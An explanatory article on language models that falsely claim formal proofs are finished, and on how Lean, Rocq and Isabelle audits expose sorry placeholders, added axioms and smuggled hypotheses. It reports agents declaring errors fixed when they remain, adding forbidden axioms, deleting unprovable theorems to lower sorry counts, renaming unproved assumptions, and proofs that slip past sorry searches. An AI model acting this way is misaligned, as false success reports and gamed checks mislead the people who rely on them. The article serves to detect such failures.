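# False Claims by Language Models That a Proof Is Finished, and How Proof Checkers Expose Them

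## Language models, proof assistants and the claim that a proof is finished

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write mathematical proofs as computer code, which a separate program can then check step by step. The model usually also writes a message describing its work to the person who asked for the proof. Sometimes that message says the proof is complete when the checking program shows a gap. Models misreport other kinds of work too, especially software, but with a proof, the program's result leaves little room for argument about whether the model finished the job.

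### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. The program checks every step of each proof. Lean is the main example here, and Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are others, each with its own language. Mathematicians use these programs to make sure that long arguments are right, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026), a paper on AI-written Rocq proofs, lists the four-colour theorem, the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system core seL4 among the field's landmarks.

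Every proof starts from a formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. As Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026), in *SorryDB*, explain, it has to define every object precisely and include every assumption that the proof will need. Here is a small theorem in Lean with an unfinished proof:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
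  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => sorry
```

The top line is the formal statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The lines below it are tactics, commands that work on goals. The Coq manual defines a goal as a conclusion still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. The tactic `induction n` replaces the goal with two others. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which `rfl` closes because both sides compute to the same number. The second is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, with the hypothesis `ih` that 0 + k = k. A proof is complete when no goal remains open and the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant, has accepted the result.

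In the example, one goal remains open, and its proof has been replaced by `sorry`, a placeholder keyword that lets Lean process the file although a proof is missing. Replacing `sorry` with `rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]`, which regroups the sum and then applies the hypothesis, would finish the proof. Until someone does that, Lean prints a warning but still records `zero_plus` as a theorem, and later proofs can cite it. Mathlib's manual describes `sorry` as a temporary device that should not appear in a final proof. Isabelle also has a `sorry` keyword, and its manual calls using it "faking". In Rocq the usual placeholder is `Admitted`, which gives up the proof and turns the statement into an axiom, something the system assumes without proof.

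Placeholders have a legitimate use in formalizing large results, where people tend to write the statements first, check that they fit together, and prove them later. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published in 2025 by the software-verification company Galois, describes a version of this routine in which each theorem began with a dummy proof that an AI model replaced in a later step. Letson and colleagues built a benchmark from such placeholders, and by January 2026 they had collected 5,663 of them from 78 Lean projects. Their scoring has to allow for projects that build successfully despite containing many placeholders, because Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof.

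Most proofs cite lemmas, auxiliary theorems that someone has already proved. Lean's main source of lemmas is Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that its user community maintains. A tactic can use a Mathlib lemma by name, as `rw` does with Lean's own lemmas in the line above. Writing Lean therefore requires a good memory for what the library contains and what each item is called, and names change as the library grows.

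### The proof and the message about it

Current models mostly do this work as agents, which means they work in steps with tools such as a file editor and a proof checker. In the usual loop, as the Galois post describes it, the agent writes a first version, runs Lean on it, reads the error messages, and revises until the errors stop. Some tasks begin with a formal statement. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, took 100 theorems from real Rocq projects, replaced each proof with `Admitted`, and asked agents to supply the missing proof without changing the statement. Other tasks begin with a textbook or a research paper, and the model has to translate the prose into the proof assistant's language. This translation is called autoformalization, and it can cover the statements, the proofs or both.

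At the end of either kind of task, the agent produces proof code and a final message describing it in ordinary prose. Lean checks only the code. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the message "is not a proof-success signal", since it does not show that the file contains a complete checked proof. Their evaluation runs Rocq on the file and counts a proof that fails the check as a failure, whatever the agent wrote about it.

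Outside such experiments, most agent systems take an agent's report that it has done a task as the outcome of the task, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs agents. People also rely on these reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmers hand off a task and come back to a report instead of following each action, so the report becomes the main account of what happened. The study did not cover mathematicians, but the same pattern applies to them. An agent that resumes the work in a later session depends on the same report, so an error in it can spread to later work.

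As models improve, people are more tempted to accept an agent's claim that a proof is finished without opening the file, because they have already watched the agent finish many others. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded in 94.7% of its attempts on Zhou and colleagues' 100 theorems.

The proofs have also become too long to read. On September 4, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to check. For the formal version, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They coordinated through Prove2Me,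 a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind Prove2Me, describes it as keeping a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs.

A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need about 150 days to get through those 13 million lines, and would learn little from them. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document from Anthropic, includes Claude's list of the proof's drawbacks, one of which is "not readable as mathematics". The proof consists of 60,474 files, almost all machine-written, and the released code has no comments. A clean build, which checks the proof, takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. Almost everyone who knows of this proof knows it through a summary. For the smaller proofs that agents write every day, the summary is usually the agent's own message.

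### Hallucination and false success claims

Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. Examples include a court case that never took place and a detail in a summary that is not in the original document. Papers on formal proof often use the word more narrowly, for invented references in the code. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, gives the example of a model that tried to finish a proof about convex sets by citing a theorem named `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which does not exist. Lean rejects the proof because it cannot find the name, so such inventions do little harm to anyone who runs the checker.

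No such obstacle prevents a model from inventing claims in its message. Yang and colleagues call such statements "unfaithful reporting", meaning false or unsupported claims that an agent makes about its own actions and results. Others call them "hallucinated success", though researchers disagree over whether "hallucination" is the right word.

Proof work allows a tighter definition. A success claim is a model's statement, in its final message or report, that the requested proof is complete. A false success claim is one that the proof checker's verdict contradicts. The claim's wording and the verdict are both on record, so identifying a false success claim doesn't require guessing what the model intended. The verdict includes warnings as well as errors. If Lean reports no errors in a file but gives a `sorry` warning, the file does not contain a complete proof, and a success claim about it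 is false.

Unfaithful reporting is a wider category than false success claims. If an agent writes that it ran a final check on the finished file but never ran it, its report is unfaithful, even if the proof is complete and its success claim is true. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction using the opposite case, observing that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately.

An accurate report that a proof is unfinished is honest and sometimes useful. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, describes three target statements that were wrong despite passing several rounds of AI review. For each one, the agent kept reporting `sorry` and proposing increasingly drastic rewrites until a human constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to re-examine the statement. If the agent had falsely claimed success,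 it would have hidden the only sign that the statements were wrong.

The Fermat project gives an example of careful wording. Late on August 17, 2026, Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, and a member of the team asked in the group chat whether the whole thing was now formalized. The platform checks each theorem separately, assuming the statements it depends on, so the mark did not mean that the whole proof had been checked. Claude replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project, with no `sorry` anywhere. This confirmed that the whole proof was formalized, which nobody had enough evidence to claim on the evening of the 17th.

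A model can also fail to prove a theorem without claiming success. Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each of 100 Rocq theorems, with no chance to run the checker and revise. The kernel accepted 21 of the 600 proofs. This low acceptance rate doesn't measure false claims of success, because the prompt asked for only the proof, without commentary.

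A model can disclose gaps in its code instead of in its message. *FATE* (2025), an algebra benchmark, shows an output from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in which comments label the gaps. One `sorry` is labeled as the continuity of a linear map, and two more as injectivity and surjectivity. Anyone who opens the file can see what is missing. If the message announced a complete proof, though, the comments would not make up for it, because the people who rely most on the message are those who do not open the file.

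Some cases are hard to classify. In *Formalizing a ring theorem with Lean 4 and Claude*, Cook (2026) asked Claude for a Lean proof of a general version of partial fractions, the school technique for splitting a complicated fraction into simpler ones. Cook's only help was to paste error messages back in. After 11 rounds the file built. Its header reads "v11 — final", but it has five sections marked `sorry`. When asked about them, Claude said it could remove three, but the code it then produced did not build.

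One of the gaps in that file can't be filled because the lemma it belongs to is false. The lemma is that, for an irreducible element p (the general counterpart of a prime number), any element a has the form a′ + q·pⁿ, where a′ shares no factor with p. In the whole numbers, if p = 2, a = 2 and n = 1, then a′ = 2 − 2q, which is even for every q and so shares the factor 2 with p. The checker accepted the lemma because `sorry` stood in for its proof. But "final" in a header is closer to a version label than to a statement that the proof is complete, and Cook, who saw the gaps at once, reports no such statement from Claude. By the definition above, the file is an unfinished proof with a misleading title.

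*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which describes experiments with agents in Rocq and Lean, reports that even with a proof assistant in place, agents sometimes try to have an unfinished task recorded as a success. In response, the experimenters had their own software recompile each file in a clean directory and inspect what the theorem depends on.

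## How a proof checker detects an unfinished proof

A Lean file with placeholders can still build, so a user who wants to know whether a theorem is proved builds the file and then has Lean list the assumptions the theorem depends on. In *ProsaBuddy*, a paper on agents that write Rocq proofs about real-time computer systems, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) accept neither an agent's claim that it has finished nor a successful build as evidence of a proof. An agent can get a file to build by weakening a definition or adding an axiom.

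### From source text to the kernel

Lean processes a file one command at a time, where a command is a top-level item such as a definition or a theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's chapter *Elaboration and Compilation*, a parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The parser catches syntax errors such as a missing bracket, but it doesn't check whether a theorem is true.

The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much smaller and makes every detail explicit. It looks up the names of lemmas, works out whatever the author left unstated, and runs the tactics. Most of the errors people see come from this stage, including those caused by an invented lemma name or a goal that is still open at the end of a proof. If elaboration succeeds, it produces a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument.

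Suppose, for example, that a file already contains `zero_plus`, the theorem that 0 + n = n, and that the next theorem is 0 + (0 + n) = n. This is a proof term for it:

```lean
(zero_plus (0 + n)).trans (zero_plus n)
```

Here `zero_plus (0 + n)` applies the earlier theorem to 0 + n, which gives 0 + (0 + n) = 0 + n, and `zero_plus n` gives 0 + n = n. `trans` combines a = b and b = c into a = c. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement. Here the type is 0 + (0 + n) = n, which matches the statement. Tactics usually produce longer terms. Typing `#print` and a theorem's name displays its term in readable form, according to a reply in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the Lean community's forum.

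*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel's design, describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logic. Tactics are programs that any user can write, and some have bugs. A faulty tactic can produce a wrong term, but the kernel checks the term before Lean records the theorem, so the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem. For the same reason, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. The kernel can also have bugs, so Lean now ships with additional kernels for rechecking proofs, as its creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

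The kernel accepts a proof containing the placeholder `sorry` because the elaborator replaces it with `sorryAx`, an axiom that supplies a proof of any statement. The elaborator cannot leave a hole instead, since the kernel accepts only complete terms. Lean lets users add axioms freely, and the kernel checks only that an axiom is well formed, not that it is true. A term containing `sorryAx` therefore has the right type, and the kernel is correct to accept it under the rules of the logic. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Axioms* warns that `sorryAx` does not belong in finished proofs because "it can be used to prove anything".

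The elaborator also inserts `sorryAx` when part of a proof fails, even if nobody typed `sorry`. *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, a page of Lean's programming documentation, calls this a "synthetic" sorry. Lean logs an error and continues with the rest of the file.

### A main theorem with an unproved lemma

Suppose that a user asks for a proof that 0 + (0 + n) = n for every natural number n, and a model writes this file:

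```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  sorry

theorem zero_plus_twice (n : Nat) : 0 + (0 + n) = n := by
  rw [zero_plus, zero_plus]

#print axioms zero_plus_twice
```

The main theorem, `zero_plus_twice`, uses the lemma `zero_plus` two times, and the lemma's proof is a placeholder. The last line is an axiom audit, a query that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the axioms behind its lemmas. Apart from small differences between versions, Lean's build command prints the following:

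```
warning: Example.lean:1:8: declaration uses 'sorry'
info: Example.lean:7:0: 'zero_plus_twice' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
Build completed successfully.
```

The warning points to line 1, where the lemma is. Lean prints no warning about the main theorem on line 4, because that theorem's own proof contains no placeholder. The usual editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* cautions that these marks appear even if the theorem depends on a lemma that uses `sorry`. Of the three lines of output, only the audit shows that the gap affects the theorem the user asked for.

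At this point the model could truthfully write "`zero_plus_twice` follows from `zero_plus`, which I have not proved" or "the file builds", though many readers would take the second statement to mean that the proof is finished. Writing "I have proved that 0 + (0 + n) = n" would be a false success claim.

Now suppose that the model replaces the placeholder with a real attempt:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
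  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc]
```

The last line regroups the sum but never applies the hypothesis `ih`, so the build fails and Lean reports an `unsolved goals` error with the remaining goal, 0 + k + 1 = k + 1. The audit still lists `sorryAx` because the elaborator has put it in the gap, although the word `sorry` no longer appears in the file. The model could truthfully report that it has proved the case n = 0 and that the other case is still open. The proof is closer to completion than the previous version, even though that version built successfully.

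Adding the hypothesis finishes the lemma:

```lean
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The build then prints no warning:

```
info: Example.lean:9:0: 'zero_plus_twice' does not depend on any axioms
Build completed successfully.
```

The model can now truthfully write that it has proved the theorem. The text of the main theorem and its proof has not changed since the start, when that claim would have been false.

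### What "it compiles" covers

The example went through three of the possible results. The full list is longer:

| What the file contains | Does it build? | Message | Axioms listed for the main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof with an error, such as an unknown lemma name | No | Error | `sorryAx`, if Lean records the theorem at all |
| A proof that leaves a goal unsolved | No | `unsolved goals` error | `sorryAx` |
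| A placeholder in the main theorem's own proof | Yes | Warning at the main theorem | `sorryAx` |
| A placeholder in a lemma that the main theorem uses | Yes | Warning at the lemma | `sorryAx` |
| An added axiom that the main theorem uses | Yes | None | The name of the axiom |
| A complete proof | Yes | None | None, or only Lean's standard axioms |

The code compiles in four of these six cases, but only one of the four is a complete proof. A file can compile even if it contains no proof. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives two lines of Lean that define a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a statement. The statement is false as written, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The lines still compile because they only define the statement, whereas an attempt to prove it would fail.

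It can also be hard to check whether a very large proof compiles at all. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

In March 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted a build log in *Silent sorry*, a forum thread started by Dillies (2025). The log came from a separate formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that he was working on, which was far from complete. In the log, an audit of the project's main theorem lists `sorryAx` and three other axioms. The next line, the last in the log, reports a successful build. A person or program that read only that line would not see that the proof was unfinished.

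The thread was about turning off placeholder warnings, which were so numerous in unfinished projects that they hid everything else. Mario Carneiro wrote a short program to do this and tried it on Buzzard's project. The warnings disappeared, but the audit still listed `sorryAx`. Another participant wondered whether such an option would break the scripts that teachers use for grading, since a student could switch the warning off. An evaluation harness, the software that runs the checker on a model's work and records pass or fail, has the same weakness if it relies only on the warning.

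Lean gives no warning when a proof uses an added axiom. The manual's chapter on axioms has a two-line example. The first line adds an axiom named `false_is_true`, which asserts a contradiction. The second uses it to prove that 2 = 5, since anything follows from a contradiction. Lean accepts both lines because people sometimes have good reasons to add an axiom, such as exploring the consequences of an idea before spending time on proving it. An audit of the theorem would list `false_is_true`, but the reader would have to notice that the axiom is absurd.

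### Why an audit is stronger than a search for "sorry"

A quick way to look for gaps is to search the code for the word `sorry`. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a careful version of this method on short lemmas that models had proved. They removed comments, so that mentions of the word there would not count, and then rejected any proof that contained `sorry`, `admit` or `sorryAx` or that declared a new axiom. This left 1,506 proofs. They searched only the models' own code, not the imported library, which is reasonable when the library is Mathlib and each file is otherwise self-contained.

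In a larger project, the placeholder may well be in another file. If `zero_plus` were in its own file, searching the file that contains `zero_plus_twice` would find nothing. Searching the whole project would find the placeholder, but also every placeholder unrelated to the theorem, and someone would have to work out which ones matter. Buzzard (2018) described a definition that depended on `sorry` through a chain of three other definitions. Lean's ordinary commands for displaying a definition and its type did not show the gap, and another user suggested `#print axioms`.

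Reading the code by hand can also fail to locate a `sorry`. In *Find which declaration uses sorry*, Brasca (2022) had a theorem whose audit listed `sorry`, and went through every declaration in its proof without finding the placeholder. Brasca suspected it was in an instance, a kind of definition that Lean looks up automatically and that need not be named in the proof. Lean now has a command, `#print sorries`, that names a declaration containing the placeholder (*Tracking uses of sorry*).

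The audit examines the proof term that the elaborator produced, not the source text. It collects the axioms in that term, then those in each lemma and definition the term mentions, and so on through all their dependencies. The result is the same wherever a lemma is located and however its source is worded.

A search for `sorry` can miss a gap even in a single short proof. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested three models on four benchmarks and ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled. In one combination of model and benchmark, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the competition problems of PutnamBench, some proofs passed a search for `sorry` but depended on `sorryAx`. These proofs exploited a known fault involving `apply?`, a tactic that looks in the library for a lemma that fits the goal. Under certain conditions, `apply?` left the goal unproved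 without producing the usual sign of a placeholder.

With 128 attempts at each of the 659 problems, the model appeared to solve 18, but the audit removed 8 of them. When Vamshi and Yang used a tree search to guide the same number of attempts, the model appeared to solve 44, and the audit removed 19. The search therefore seemed to add 26 solved problems before the audit, but added 15 after it. The other two models produced no proofs of this kind on any of the benchmarks, so the fault was specific to one model. Only the audit made this difference between the models visible.

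An audit does not have to come back empty. Lean has three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics uses constantly and which the manual calls benign:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once someone has grouped them together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has at least one. Lean uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false.

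Any other name in the list needs an explanation. Looking only for `sorryAx` is not enough, because `sorry` can be redefined. In the *Silent sorry* thread, Tomas Skrivan showed how to make it use a custom axiom named `silentSorryAxiom`. Lean then prints no placeholder warning, and the audit lists the custom name in place of `sorryAx`. A name containing `_native` is less worrying. It means that compiled code did a calculation, such as adding up a long list of numbers, and the kernel accepted the answer without checking it. The theorem then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

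The list of axioms a proof depends on can change without any change to the proof itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a web page that rechecks 26 Lean files, gives a theorem with a one-line proof that depends on `propext` and `Quot.sound` in Lean 4.35.0. In version 4.36.0, the same file also depends on `Classical.choice`, because the newer release uses a different proof of a library fact. So it makes more sense for an audit to allow all three standard axioms than to require an exact list.

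### The equivalents in Rocq and Isabelle

Rocq works much like Lean. Tactics build a proof term, and the kernel checks it when the author closes the proof with `Qed`. The tactic `admit` skips a goal, but `Qed` then fails, and the author has to end with `Admitted` instead. The ProsaBuddy agents use this to test their plans. In one example, the agent plans to prove a + c ≤ b + d from two smaller facts, a ≤ b and c ≤ d. It writes `admit` in place of the missing proofs and ends with `Admitted`. If Rocq accepts the file, the smaller facts imply the larger one, and the agent can start proving them.

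Rocq's audit command is `Print Assumptions`, and Lean's equivalent is `#print axioms` (Lean forum thread started by Palmskog, 2019). If a theorem depends on no axioms, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context". Rocq turns an admitted lemma into an axiom and lists it under its own name. No shared label like Lean's `sorryAx` distinguishes an unfinished lemma from an axiom that someone added on purpose, so a reader has to recognise the names.

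Isabelle's kernel is a module of functions that each carry out one step of reasoning, and it does not normally build a proof term. Other code can create a theorem only by calling these functions. The exception is an oracle, a source of theorems that the kernel accepts without a derivation, and `sorry` uses an oracle named `skip_proof`. The command `thm_oracles` follows a theorem's dependencies and lists the oracles behind it, but not added axioms, which a user has to look for separately. Isabelle is stricter than Lean about placeholders, because a command-line build fails if it meets `sorry` unless the user has turned on the `quick_and_dirty` option.

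### Assumptions written into the theorem

None of these commands shows an assumption that the author has written into the theorem itself. Here is a version of the main theorem that uses no lemma:

```lean
theorem zero_plus_twice (h : ∀ m : Nat, 0 + m = m) (n : Nat) :
    0 + (0 + n) = n := by
  rw [h, h]
```

The code builds without a warning, and according to `#print axioms` it does not depend on any axioms. The theorem now states only that 0 + (0 + n) = n if 0 + m = m for every m, and the kernel has checked this. The unproved lemma has become a hypothesis, `h`, which anyone who wants to use the theorem must prove first. A model could truthfully describe this code as "no errors, no `sorry`, no axioms", but it has not proved the theorem the user asked for, which does not include `h`.

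Most theorems need hypotheses, so a hypothesis is not necessarily a gap. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, assumes that n is greater than 2. The only way to catch an extra hypothesis is to compare the theorem with the one the user requested. If the task came with a formal statement, software such as Lean's `comparator` can do this. It checks that the two statements and all the definitions they use match exactly, and that the proof depends only on permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. If the model wrote the formal statement itself, there is no trusted formal version to check it against, so someone has to compare it with the original prose.

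Hidden assumptions of this kind delayed a large 2026 project in which Lu, Deng and colleagues used agents to formalize part of a major result in quantum complexity theory (*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*). On April 29, only one explicit `sorry` was left, in the main theorem, but the project's records showed that 114 of its 283 target definitions and results were not fully formalized. When agents could not construct an object that a proof needed, they had sometimes added the assumption that it existed. These proofs compiled, but any proof that used their results then had to supply the missing step. One lemma assumed key properties of the measurement it was supposed to construct.

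To repair this, the agents restored the intended statements, even where that meant putting a `sorry` placeholder back. The number of placeholders rose from one to ten in May because gaps that a search had been unable to find were marked again. The agents closed the last gap on May 23.

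## The forms a false success claim takes

The table lists five ways a claim that a proof is finished can be false, each of which leaves different evidence in the checker's output. The forms overlap; for example, a proof that cites a nonexistent lemma also produces an error.

| What the model reports | What checking the proof shows |
|---|---|
| Everything is fixed | Errors or open goals remain |
| The proof is complete, and the file builds | A `sorry` warning, with `sorryAx` in the axiom audit |
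| The theorem is proved, with no `sorry` left | An added axiom in the audit, or an extra hypothesis in the theorem |
| The proof is complete and rests on a named library lemma | An error, because no lemma has that name |
| Another agent has finished the proof | A gap in the other agent's file, which the reporting agent never checked |

There is much better evidence about faulty code than about false claims of success. Researchers have counted large numbers of invented lemmas and leftover placeholders, but most accounts of false claims are short descriptions by people who did not publish what the model wrote.

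### Errors remain, and the model reports that everything is fixed

The plainest case comes from *Claude 4 agent in VS Code* (vanhulle, 2025), a question posted on the Lean community's forum in June 2025. The user was running Anthropic's Claude 4 as an agent inside a code editor and found it one of the better models at reasoning about Lean and fixing errors. But the model often stopped before it had solved all the problems and declared everything fixed.

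vanhulle wondered whether some setting was keeping Claude from seeing Lean's output. Oliver Dressler replied that the editor's agent could read the files and some of the error messages, but not most of the InfoView, the panel that shows a Lean user which goals are still open. Dressler recommended an add-on, `lean-lsp-mcp`, that lets an agent ask for the open goals at any point in a file and read every error and warning. Eric Vergo had seen the same behavior in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a simpler workaround. At the start of each session, Vergo told Claude to save the full output of the build to a text file, which it could then read.

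An agent that falsely claims a proof is finished may never have seen the remaining errors, or it may have seen them and ignored them. These are different mistakes, but vanhulle posted no transcript, so the thread doesn't show which happened. After installing the add-on, vanhulle reported having much less text to copy and paste but didn't say whether the false announcements had stopped.

The Galois post from the same year describes many failures of Claude Code but no false announcement of this kind. Sometimes the agent got stuck on an error and repeatedly tried similar fixes, or failed several times to correct a simple mistake, often a syntax error. The author was directing the work one step at a time and asked the agent to commit its changes only after a clean build, so a premature announcement would have had little effect. Claude Code also ran the build itself and read the errors, but this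 can't fully explain the difference, because Vergo was using Claude Code too.

More recent models prove far more, but they can still stop early. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on FATE-X, the hardest 100 problems in the FATE algebra benchmark. It solved 63 with its usual tools and prompt, and 73 with the researchers' own Lean tools and prompt. The same model solved 83 in their evaluation harness, also called h1, which sends the model back to work each time a separate program rejects its proof. The researchers explain that a model with access to this program can still stop without running it, or give up after a rejection. Stopping early is only half of what vanhulle described, since a model that gives up can report that instead of claiming success.

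### The file builds, but placeholders remain

A false claim of success has more support when the project builds. In *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, Pegden (2026) describes early experiments that led to Trellis, a system in which agents formalize research papers. In the simplest ones, a script kept asking an agent to continue until the agent reported that it was done. The agent could report this too soon, when Lean built the project successfully but `sorry` still stood in for some of the proofs.

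The script is likely to miss this error. It prompts the agent to continue if the agent accurately reports that two lemmas are missing, but stops when the agent reports that it is done, without checking whether that is true. Every run that ends as intended therefore ends with an untested success claim. Pegden does not name the models in these experiments or count the false reports, but treats such reports as a basic reason for Trellis to run its own builds where the agents cannot interfere.

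*FATE* contains a stranger example from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model trained to write Lean proofs. The model had to prove that the automorphisms of a square's symmetry group, which are the rearrangements of the group's elements that preserve its structure, form a group with that same structure. It proposed a line of preparation followed by `sorry`. In its reasoning, it called this "admittedly cheating" but added that it matched the requirements of the Lean problem.

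The first part of that remark is accurate, but the second is false because the benchmark rejects every proof that contains `sorry`. The model made the remark in its reasoning, not in a report to a user, so it is a doubtful example of a success claim. It does show that a model can state the difference between a proof and a file that Lean will process, and still propose the file.

For *FATE*, Lean experts examined failed Lean proofs from two 2025 models, in cases where the model's preceding prose argument was correct. They examined 39 such attempts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 71 from DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. The experts put leftover placeholders in the same category as repetitive output and unmatched brackets, and found at least one fault from this category in 19 of the 39 attempts and 18 of the 71. The number of attempts with placeholders could be much lower, because these counts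 cover the whole category.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, tested models on two kinds of computer-generated problem: proving whether a small Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) ever halts, and proving that two formulas mixing arithmetic with operations on individual bits always give the same result. They classed 8,871 of about 182,000 errors (4.88%) as "voluntary give up", meaning that the model left `sorry` under a goal without trying any tactic. One attempt can contain many errors, so this percentage is not the share of attempts in which models gave up.

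Both analyses measure unfinished code. Neither measures how often a model told someone that the code was finished.

### The hard step becomes an assumption

An agent can also remove a placeholder by assuming the fact it was supposed to prove. In the forum thread that vanhulle started, Vergo reported that Claude Code had added new axioms despite explicit instructions not to, and had reduced the number of `sorry` placeholders by deleting theorems it could not prove. After either change, the agent could correctly report that no `sorry` remains, but it would be false to say that the requested theorem is proved.

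An axiom at least appears in the audit. A hypothesis does not, and an agent can move one from lemma to lemma for a long time. Here is a small version, using the fact that 0 + m = m from the earlier example:

```lean
def AdditiveNormalForm : Prop := ∀ m : Nat, 0 + m = m

theorem normal_form_of_reduction (h : ∀ m : Nat, 0 + m = m) :
    AdditiveNormalForm := h

theorem zero_plus_twice_of_normal_form (h : AdditiveNormalForm) (n : Nat) :
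    0 + (0 + n) = n := (h (0 + n)).trans (h n)
```

The first line gives the unproved fact that 0 + m = m an impressive name, `AdditiveNormalForm`. The first theorem derives `AdditiveNormalForm` from that fact, and the second derives the target from `AdditiveNormalForm`. Everything compiles without a placeholder or an axiom. An agent could report that it had reduced the target to `AdditiveNormalForm`, and then `AdditiveNormalForm` to a simple statement about addition. Both reports would be true, but 0 + m = m would still be unproved.

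Pegden calls this "empty wrapping" and saw it in systems that already guarded against placeholders and altered theorems. Agents repeatedly told the reviewing agent that they had reduced the problem to something else. In one experiment, a file grew to thousands of lines, and nearly every lemma in it derived its conclusion from an unproved hypothesis. Over about 150 rounds, the agents renamed and repackaged this hypothesis without removing any open assumptions.

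These were claims of progress, and they would become false success claims only if an agent reported that it had proved the target. They are still hard to detect because the usual measures of progress don't help. As Pegden points out, wrapping increases the number of lines, and the number of placeholders means little when one `sorry` can replace the proof of an entire theorem.

### The proof cites lemmas that do not exist

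Models that write Lean from memory often make mistakes about its library, Mathlib. In *FATE*, experts found "Mathlib hallucinations" in 35 of the 39 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 70 of the 71 by DeepSeek-R1. These include invented lemmas, real lemmas under a wrong name, and real lemmas whose conclusions do not have the form the model expected. The models had to write each proof in one pass and could not run Lean to correct their mistakes.

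Hallucination was also the largest category for Zhang and colleagues, with 122,404 errors, or 67% of the total. OpenAI's o4-mini used a nonexistent tactic, `bv_simp`. Kimina-Prover, a smaller model trained on proofs, changed the name `nth_cfg` in the problem to `nth_configuration`. Goedel-Prover, another small model, wrote a proof by induction about a number sequence unrelated to the question. Such errors appeared consistently in the models with 7 billion parameters and much less often in the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

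Using a lemma that does not exist in the code is a mistake, but it becomes part of a false success claim only when the model also reports that the proof is complete. A model without access to Lean may be unable to find out that the lemma is missing.

A model writing a proof in prose can rely on a missing result without naming it. The main difficulty in one *FATE* problem is showing that the polynomial xⁱ − yʲ cannot be factored when i and j have no common factor. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, skipped this step by calling it a known result from algebra. In Lean, it would have had to name a real lemma to do this without an assumption or a placeholder.

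These counts describe models from 2025. Later models still get names wrong, but many now work in a loop that returns the error to them. When Cook asked Claude for Lean proofs in 2026, the first versions did not build. Cook attributed many of the errors to changes in Mathlib and some to hallucination. Claude fixed them over several rounds of pasted error messages.

Moalla and colleagues tested another harness, AxProverBase, in which the model rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. Invalid names in library imports caused 42.2% of its failed compilations. This cannot happen in h1, because the file already imports all of Mathlib. The h1 instructions also tell the model not to cite a theorem named as if it held the finished proof, such as the problem's own name with `_proved` added. That would be the extreme case of an invented lemma, because it would replace the whole argument.

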